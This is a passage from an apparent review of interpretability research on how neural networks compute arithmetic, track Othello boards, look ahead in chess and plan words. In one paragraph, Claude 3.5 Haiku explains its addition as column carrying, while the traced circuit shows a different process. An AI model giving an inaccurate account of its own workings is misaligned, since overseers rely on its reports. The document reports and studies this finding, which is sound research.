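For 240 and 180 degrees, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, the position of 2. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, but a full turn of 360 doesn't change a cosine or a sine, so no separate step subtracts 12. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end along a line.

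To score a possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between one number and the next. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. On a single circle with 113 positions, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five circles. Adding one moves a number 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores close to 1 on all five.

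Several tests support this account. Five waves of the predicted form explain 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When the researchers replaced the real logits with these waves, the network's loss on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. The description is short, and its intermediate quantities correspond to parts of the network that the researchers could remove. But most neurons follow waves of a single frequency, so a map of one neuron would show a repeating pattern and give little hint of the whole procedure.

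### The Pizza, and what the variants share

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn this procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the Clock and found an alternative, the Pizza, in networks with constant attention weights. These networks also place numbers on a circle, but they average the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees. Every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 30 degrees to 210. The network then only has to identify the line. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60, which is the position of 2. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which a network can do with attention, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

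The Pizza fails on numbers that lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formulas for the logits reflect this weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0 when two numbers are opposite on the circle, so every answer gets the same score. The Pizza and the Clock can give the same answers in a finished network and still predict different failures, which is the kind of evidence Marr recommended. Zhong and colleagues exposed the failures by keeping one circle at a time in networks that add modulo 59. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. That network's accuracy was 32.8% with one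 circle and 91.4% with three. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so combining several unreliable copies of the procedure can correct their errors. A standard transformer, which used the Clock, reached 100% with three circles.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how numbers can be identified by their remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by separately finding the sum's remainders when divided by 7 and by 13.

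The theorem does not help with a prime such as 67, which has no smaller factors to use, but a network can do something similar with approximate groups. Suppose the numbers are placed around a circle so that adding 1 moves 6/67 of a turn. Adding 11 then moves 66/67 of a turn, almost a full circle, so 0, 11, 22 and 33 end up next to each other. A neuron that responds to position on this circle responds almost equally to these numbers, much like an approximate rule about multiples of 11. McCracken and colleagues found that a typical first-layer neuron responds most when each operand belongs to a particular group of this kind, and raises the logits of the matching group of answers. Anyone who looked only at that neuron would reasonably call it a direct heuristic.

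One of their theorems explains why a network needs only a few circles. If a network adds modulo 113 with four random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of scoring more than 0.4 above every wrong one, on a scale where each frequency contributes at most 1. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies are enough for a margin of 0.6. The number of circles in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the networks used the Clock, the Pizza or no attention.

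The abstract algorithm is this general because it leaves out how a network combines the operands, so we can't use it to predict which pairs will cause trouble. McCracken and colleagues call it an algorithm throughout, but in an appendix they place it at Marr's computational level. Whether two networks share an algorithm evidently depends on how much detail the description includes.

A procedure can look tidy or messy depending on the mathematics researchers use to look for it. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found networks that seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which a network can do on a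 circle. When the analysis arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear clusters. This does not show that language models multiply in the same way, but it supports the earlier worry about types of heuristic defined by hand.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums with operands from 0 to 99. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a single circle cannot be enough: 7, 17 and 27 all have the same position on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers. The researchers proposed that the models combine several circles with a straight line:

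helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine quantities, and the matrix C converts them into directions in the residual stream. With one circle and a line, the points form a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. The number 37 is half a turn around the circle with period 2, two fifths of a turn around the circle with period 5, seven tenths around the circle with period 10, and 37 hundredths around the circle with period 100.

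To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first operand and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer, then did the same with the real activation and with a general-purpose statistical summary of it that, like the helix, had nine dimensions. The results below are from each method's best layer.

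| Task | Real activation | Helix | General summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix restores about 86% of the effect for addition, and more for subtraction. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the general summary, which suggests that GPT-J also represents numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

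Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed a version of the Clock for GPT-J. The model represents each operand as a helix, and attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the equals sign. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into logits. The evidence for the sum helix is good. In some layers, patching in its nine quantities restored more of the answer than patching in a general 27-dimensional summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to individual neurons with a formula based on the helix. They selected about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, replaced their inputs with values from the formula and set all other neurons to their average values. This gave roughly 75% of the performance that the same neurons had with their real inputs.

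The proposal is weakest at the step that gives the Clock its name, multiplying sines and cosines to turn two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this multiplication, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small network either. GPT-J might instead combine the helices by a method closer to the Pizza. The formula for the sum also fits Llama3.1-8B less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified procedure, partly because Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama3-8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

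One plausible reason for a model to use circles is that small errors in position matter much less on a circle with only two or ten points than on a line with 100 closely spaced ones. GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 lie very close to a straight line, but adding along that line gives the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums up to 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of them right.

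### Rough size and exact remainders

Large and small circles have different roles. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied the older model GPT-2-XL after extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, which brought its accuracy to 99.74%. They converted the output of each layer into logits, which are scores for the possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 gives higher logits to even numbers, and the one in layer 45 gives higher logits to numbers that end in 8. Other layers give higher logits to numbers close to 108. In the final logits, waves with long periods have a broad peak around 108, and waves with short periods pick out the exact number. The five strongest waves are enough to give the right answer.

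This resembles the invented example in which one rule gave the approximate size of 226 − 68 and others fixed its last digit and its remainder. Zhou and colleagues describe the same kind of split, but as one pattern of waves instead of a list of rules. When they removed the long waves from the attention layers, or the short waves from the MLP layers, performance did not drop. In this model, attention mainly supplies the remainders and the MLPs mainly supply the size, whereas in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B the MLP neurons handle short periods as well. The procedure also depends on earlier training. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on addition used only long waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when the researchers gave it number representations from a model trained on ordinary text.

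*Circuit Tracing* provides evidence from a different method. It builds a replacement model, in which more interpretable components stand in for the MLPs, and graphs how these components influence one another on a given prompt. In 2025, its developers used this method to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has two parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

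The last-digit path works like a table of one-digit sums, which schoolchildren also memorise. The method differs from column addition in the tens digit, which comes from the rough path's estimate of size instead of a carry. To test the two accounts, a researcher could replace the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 2 plus ends in 2" and leave the rough path alone. If the model adds in columns, the answer should be 84, because 2 + 2 produces no carry. If it combines two paths, the answer should be 94, the number ending in 4 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92.

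The researchers did a similar experiment on a less obvious kind of addition. In academic references, the year of a journal article is often the volume number added to the year before the journal began, as in 36 + 1959 = 1995. The same last-digit feature is active when the model predicts that year, and replacing it with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The result shows that the feature affects the answer and that the model uses it for more than plain sums. It is still consistent with column addition, because 9 + 9 carries a one just as 6 + 9 does.

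The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for this prompt contained the same two paths as before, but not the procedure it described. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about which of these accounts is right. The graph is not conclusive either, since it comes from a replacement model that only approximates the original.

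### Months without a circle of months

Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but unlike the small networks, it does not work out "six months after August" by rotating around that circle. Feucht and colleagues found this by searching for directions in the activations that let them swap one quantity at a time between prompts. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the result worked almost every time. This layer therefore combines the two inputs, but the circle of months does not reliably appear at the position of the answer until layers 22 to 25.

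The researchers concluded that the model instead adds 6 and 8 first. If so, the result should be interchangeable between a question about months and a plain sum. When they patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched in the other direction, the plain sum came out as 14 and never as the name of a month. Results of 3 and 15 both eventually become March, and a circle with 12 positions would have made them identical, but they stayed distinct at this stage.

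The experiment also showed where many of the model's mistakes occur. Llama-3.1-8B often fails when a question goes past the end of the year, as with "twenty months after October". When the researchers patched the results of such failed questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

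The 28 neurons in layer 18 account for most of that layer's MLP contribution to plain sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept these neurons and zeroed the rest of the layer's MLP, accuracy was still 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers. They suspect their selection missed some of the neurons for longer periods.

### How a heuristic can belong to a circle

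A neuron that reads a circle can look exactly like a modulo heuristic, which responds to numbers with a certain remainder. Let s be the result of a sum, and suppose that the model represents it on a circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees. A neuron could compute

ReLU(cos(36° × (s − 8)) − 0.9)

If s is 158, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.1. If s is 157 or 159, the cosine is about 0.81, so the ReLU gives zero. The neuron is active only when the result ends in 8. A researcher who mapped its activity would see evenly spaced diagonal stripes and correctly label it "the result ends in 8". The circle explains how the neuron comes to follow this rule and why other neurons follow similar rules for other digits.

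The neuron's output may also be periodic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when an important neuron in GPT-J responds to the sum mainly with one period, such as 10, its effect on the logits often has the same period. Feucht and colleagues found a closer match in Llama-3.1-8B. Its 28 addition neurons have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined output of the period-5 neurons points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The groups of neurons with other periods also point to the remainders for their periods.

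In the months task, at least, the model uses some heuristic neurons to compute the sum, not just to read out one that already exists. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies two readings of its input. In one neuron, the first reading is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron responds to a combination of operands, so it can contribute to the sum before the sum has been computed. About 17 of the 28 neurons work this way on questions about hours, days and months. On plain sums, none of them separates the operands as cleanly, and the operands seem to be partly combined before they reach the layer.

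Two neurons with period 2 are especially close to simple rules. One is active when an even number is added to an odd one, so the sum is odd, and the other when both numbers are even, so the sum is even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero, some of the probability moved from the right month to the months next to it. The model's answer was still roughly right, but the model was less able to rule out numbers of the wrong parity. Explanations based on heuristics and on circles both predict this result, and both can be true of the network at once.

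The two descriptions sometimes make different predictions. A separate rule for each last digit need not raise the logits of neighbouring digits, but a neuron that pushes towards 8 on a circle should raise numbers ending in 7 and 9 almost as much as those ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a pattern between these two in GPT-J. The neurons' effects on the logits repeat at regular intervals, but their shapes are too complicated to be simple waves. Some heuristics also match no obvious circle, such as the one for multiples of 13, because none of the known circles has that period.

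Intervening on a whole circle is a stronger test. If many neurons share a circle, setting its angle to match another number should change the answer to match, on every kind of prompt. Feucht and colleagues found circles using only plain sums, then set their angles during questions about months, days and hours. The answers shifted towards the intended targets. We would not expect this from a collection of rules with no common representation. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their usual size for this to work, so the model probably uses other signals too.

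Another result is easier to explain with circles than with rules about ranges. When the researchers patched the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 increased. The two numbers have the same position on every circle in the model, because 100 is a multiple of all six periods. A heuristic for results between 10 and 20 would not promote 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it works with months, because month calculations never require them.

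### What the errors suggest

GPT-J's wrong answers to sums are evidence that it doesn't use column addition. When it gets a sum wrong, its answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If missed carries caused the low answers, they should come mostly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, since only those require a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. They point out that GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores, and a general bias towards smaller numbers makes the lower one more common. A bag of heuristics with reliable rules for the last digit and less reliable ones for size would make the same mistakes, so the mistakes don't show whether the heuristics share a circle.

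In longer sums, which a model writes one digit at a time, carrying does seem to matter, though not as schools teach it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and studied its activations as it wrote each digit. They describe the carry in terms of a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

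For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The first column adds up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down to get the carry. An error of 0.05 doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but it can change the carry from 1 to 2 when Φ is 1.98.

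The model's errors fit this proposal. They are usually off by one and are concentrated where Φ is close to a whole number. In the final layer, activations for columns with the same sum lie along a path ordered by Φ, and the mistakes tend to fall between the clusters for neighbouring digits. The proposal might also explain why the models that Bie and colleagues tested mishandled carries from columns that add up to 9 or 10, since either sum puts Φ close to 1 when adding two numbers. If the proposal is right, Qwen3-4B has an intermediate quantity that acts as a carry, and a researcher who looked only for a variable with the values 0, 1 and 2 would misdescribe it.

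Multiplication does not follow the same pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models and tried to fit the carry account to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on pairs of two-digit numbers. The carry account did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Carries in multiplication are larger and more variable because the model has to add up several partial products. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, by contrast, most errors were off by one.

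A model could make such errors if it represented whether a digit is odd or even separately from the digit itself, as a circle with period 2 would allow. Neither column multiplication with occasional slips nor a noisy carry would predict them. But Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so they offer the circle as a hypothesis. The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent from Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Those two models got fewer than 30% of the multiplications right, so their errors may be too close to guesses to reveal a method.

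## Heuristics and look-ahead in game-playing and sequence models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, which might explain why their methods look untidy. By contrast, researchers can train a network only on a board game, and they know the game's rules exactly. Studies of such networks have found many local heuristics, but also signs that some networks keep track of the board or look several moves ahead.

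### A record of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has. The trapped discs then become the player's, so the disc on a square can change owner many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. The version used in most later studies has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and was trained on games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, there is no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability. The model never receives the rules or a picture of the board, but Li and colleagues found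 that its top prediction was illegal in only about 0.01% of cases.

One way to predict this well is to keep a record of the board. In early tests, linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. As Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then used linear probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These were right more than 99% of the time from the end of the fourth layer, and editing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's predictions. As with multiplication modulo a prime, choosing the right coordinates made a representation that had looked complicated simple.

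Singh and colleagues checked whether the model keeps a second copy of the board elsewhere. They removed the directions that their probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing among three options. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had also learned the layout of the board.

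Othello-GPT therefore seems to first reconstruct the board from the list of moves and then use the board to find the legal moves. At this level of detail, the model has something like an algorithm, with an intermediate representation of the board that researchers can change. The dispute is about how the model carries out each step.

### Many small rules

In a 2024 interim report, four researchers argued that both stages rely on bags of heuristics. For the second stage, they listed every pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The corner A1 has 18 such patterns, since a line can run in three directions and trap between one and six discs. They counted 1,036 patterns over the whole board and looked for neurons that detect them.

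The researchers scored each neuron with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the neuron is active whenever one of its patterns is present and never otherwise. A neuron could cover several patterns as long as they all made the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0), such neurons detected 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 above 0.99. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that serve more than one move, the share rose to 90.6%.

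The ablation results were much less striking. Removing these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they support by an average of only 1.5%, though it hardly affected other moves. Several neurons may support each move, or the neurons may matter less than expected from their scores. In the final layer, layer 7, removing pattern neurons raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suspect that this helps the model spread probability evenly. A move that is legal along three lines may get support from three sets of neurons, but it should be no more probable than a move that is legal along one.

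Most of the evidence about the first stage comes from a single worked example. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces a rule that pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when the opponent has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is usually right, because the new disc has often trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is wrong if the move trapped discs in another direction and B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player. In that case, the record of those squares stays wrong for longer, until later layers correct it.

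The same note presents it only as a hypothesis that the model builds the whole board from many such rules. The interim report offers some indirect support, because the model's record of a square often swings back and forth between layers, as one would expect if the model were adding up many unreliable rules. The four researchers said they could not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules, but their best guess was that there was none.

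Singh and colleagues later automated the search. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as "is E2 empty?", to predict its activation. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they replaced well-fitted neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activations reduced accuracy much more, especially in layers 5 and 6.

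They also tested whether a neuron matters for the pattern its tree describes. For each square, they removed the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the central area, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34.4% of the positions with the matching pattern and in 7.9% of the others. The neurons evidently do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the matching positions the move kept at least 10% of its probability, so the model must also compute the move's legality in other ways.

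Single-neuron rules may not capture some of the model's methods. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jim Maar that identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. They describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based, and their trees do not cover them.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

Othello-GPT cannot update the board after every move, as a programmer's loop probably would, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only 8 layers, numbered 0 to 7. Within a single pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, including at earlier positions. Suppose the board after move 29 is complete at the end of layer 5. The model could use it in layer 6 to work out the board after move 30, and in layer 7 to add move 31, but it would have no layer left for move 32.

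This rules out one algorithm, and it gives a reason to expect rules that are "probably right", since the model has to estimate the current board without having fully computed the earlier ones. It doesn't rule out every short procedure. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate any system that has a finite number of states and changes state by a fixed rule with each input, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

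A network can combine a series of changes before applying them. Suppose a light switch is given 64 instructions, each either "flip" or "leave alone". Any two consecutive instructions can be combined into one. Two flips, for example, are equivalent to "leave alone". The network can therefore reduce the 64 instructions to 32, then 16, and so on. After six rounds, one instruction is left, and the network applies it to the switch's starting position. This procedure takes only a few lines to describe, although it doesn't work out the state of the switch after each instruction in turn.

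Doing this for Othello is much harder. The construction by Liu and colleagues requires a network whose width grows with the number of possible states, and Othello has far too many possible boards. The combined effect of ten moves also depends on the starting board, and there may be no compact way to write it down. The depth argument therefore leaves open whether a model of this size could contain a more orderly method. Such a method might not look orderly from inside the model, since even a standard parallel circuit for addition consists of many simple local operations.

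Some trained networks learn to combine changes in this way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They found no evidence that the models followed the objects step by step. In many of the models, the longest sequence whose result a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements.

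Other models used a heuristic as the first step of a longer method. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a model can find the parity of a whole sequence by counting the odd rearrangements in it. For three objects, knowing the parity leaves three of the six possible orders. The models then used the combining procedure to choose among those three. Models that used the parity heuristic generally did worse on long sequences. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned, so Li, Guo and Andreas would have got a misleading picture from a single training run.

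### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Researchers who study the network switch off the search, so the network has to choose a move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network receives the current board as input and doesn't have to reconstruct it. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model, which lets researchers intervene on one square at a time.

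Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether Leela, the network in the title, considers future moves or only reacts to the current board. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal representation of h4 should contain information about the rook's move before the knight has moved.

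The researchers found three kinds of evidence for this:

- **Patching:** They changed a small detail of the board, such as the position of one piece, and copied the resulting activations into the original run one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, which is enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55.
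- **Attention:** One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.
- **Probes:** A simple probe could predict the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

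Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. The results varied greatly with the type of position. When two lines of play were available, disrupting the squares of one often led the network to choose the other.

A critic of the look-ahead study replied that the network could have learned multi-move patterns instead. It might recognise a certain arrangement of knight, pawn, rook and king as a whole, including that the rook can reach h4. Storing information about h4 and moving that information to g6 would then be useful, even if the network did not work out what happens after each move. The difference matters for generalisation, because a look-ahead procedure should work in unfamiliar positions, while a library of patterns needs many examples of each pattern.

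The critic tested this on 1,895 composed chess problems that have only one winning move and tend to look unlike ordinary games. Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. It solved problems with long forced mates more often than those with short ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were calculating. A player who had seen a forced mate would be almost certain of winning, but the network estimated White's chance of winning at about 40% on the forced mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it failed.

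A researcher on the look-ahead study replied that these problems may be so hard that the network often finds the first move by luck, which the filter with a weaker network was meant to prevent. But the researcher also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that the results could fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

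Later evidence supports a mixture of heuristics and look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer already preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The three tests for look-ahead gave much the same results in these "forgotten" puzzles as in the solved ones. The winning move was usually a check or a capture, often with a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move.

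Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, a sensible heuristic in most positions. When they shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had got right, so it does more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. The multi-move objection also applies to this study, because it uses the same tests for look-ahead. The study does show that the final output can be a poor guide to what earlier layers have computed, which makes the critic's 40% figure harder to interpret.

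### Different laws for different galaxies

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to see how it handles a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of their positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the model had worked out the physics behind the orbits, this should have been easy, since Newton's law gives the force directly:

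F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. The researchers also applied a formula-fitting program to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. It found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks.

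This comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a model given only orbits has little chance of inferring the mass, which it needs to predict the force correctly. The strange formulas may partly result from the absence of the planet's mass from the data.

The Othello results in the same study do not have this problem, because the list of moves completely determines the board. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether different games that lead to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Models trained to write out the board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to group boards by which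 moves they allow.

The test by Vafa and colleagues measures something different from the probes that read the board with 99% accuracy, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A probe shows that information is present, and the edits to Othello-GPT's record of the board show that the model uses it to choose legal moves. The test shows what a model relies on when further training changes its weights. A model could keep an accurate record of the board that serves only its original task. That record would be a real part of how the model predicts moves without being a general understanding of Othello.

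### Planning a word in advance

Two studies from 2026 looked for planning in language models, where the difference between storing information and using it also mattered. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word, and the representation must also shape the words before it. Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent "accountant".

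Among Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an". Its features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same features, and often gave the right article when the researchers made those features five times as strong.

The same models planned little when writing rhyming couplets, which require planning further ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models often ended the second line with the new rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not make that rhyme any easier to reach. The models mostly wrote the line and retrieved the rhyme from the earlier text as they neared the end. Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning procedure and conclude that planning abilities develop piecemeal,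 with different circuits for different tasks.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters write rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, patching in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The same patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme. Probing alone would have suggested that all three models plan the rhyme in the same way.

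### What a search for rules can miss

Simple rules are the easiest structures to find, so researchers may find them whether or not they account for most of a model's behaviour. The decision trees for Othello-GPT show how a method can favour such rules. To describe a pattern with three trapped discs exactly, a tree has to check five squares: the empty one, the three discs and the disc at the far end. A tree limited to four checks in a row cannot do this. The method also examines one neuron at a time, so it would miss a quantity that exists only in the combined activity of many neurons, as the helix does in GPT-J. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

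The chess studies have the opposite bias, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions likely to need look-ahead and kept only about 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. This is a reasonable way to show that look-ahead exists, but it can't measure how often the network uses it. Nobody has applied the same methods to ordinary positions, where simple patterns might be enough. The researchers say they would first need a better account of how look-ahead combines with heuristics.

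A more demanding test is how much of a model's behaviour the discovered rules can reproduce on their own. The tree experiments test this only partly, because they replaced the neurons that trees describe well and left the others as trained. In layer 5, trees do not describe 1,135 of the 2,048 neurons well.

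## Whether an unordered set of processes is an algorithm in Marr's sense

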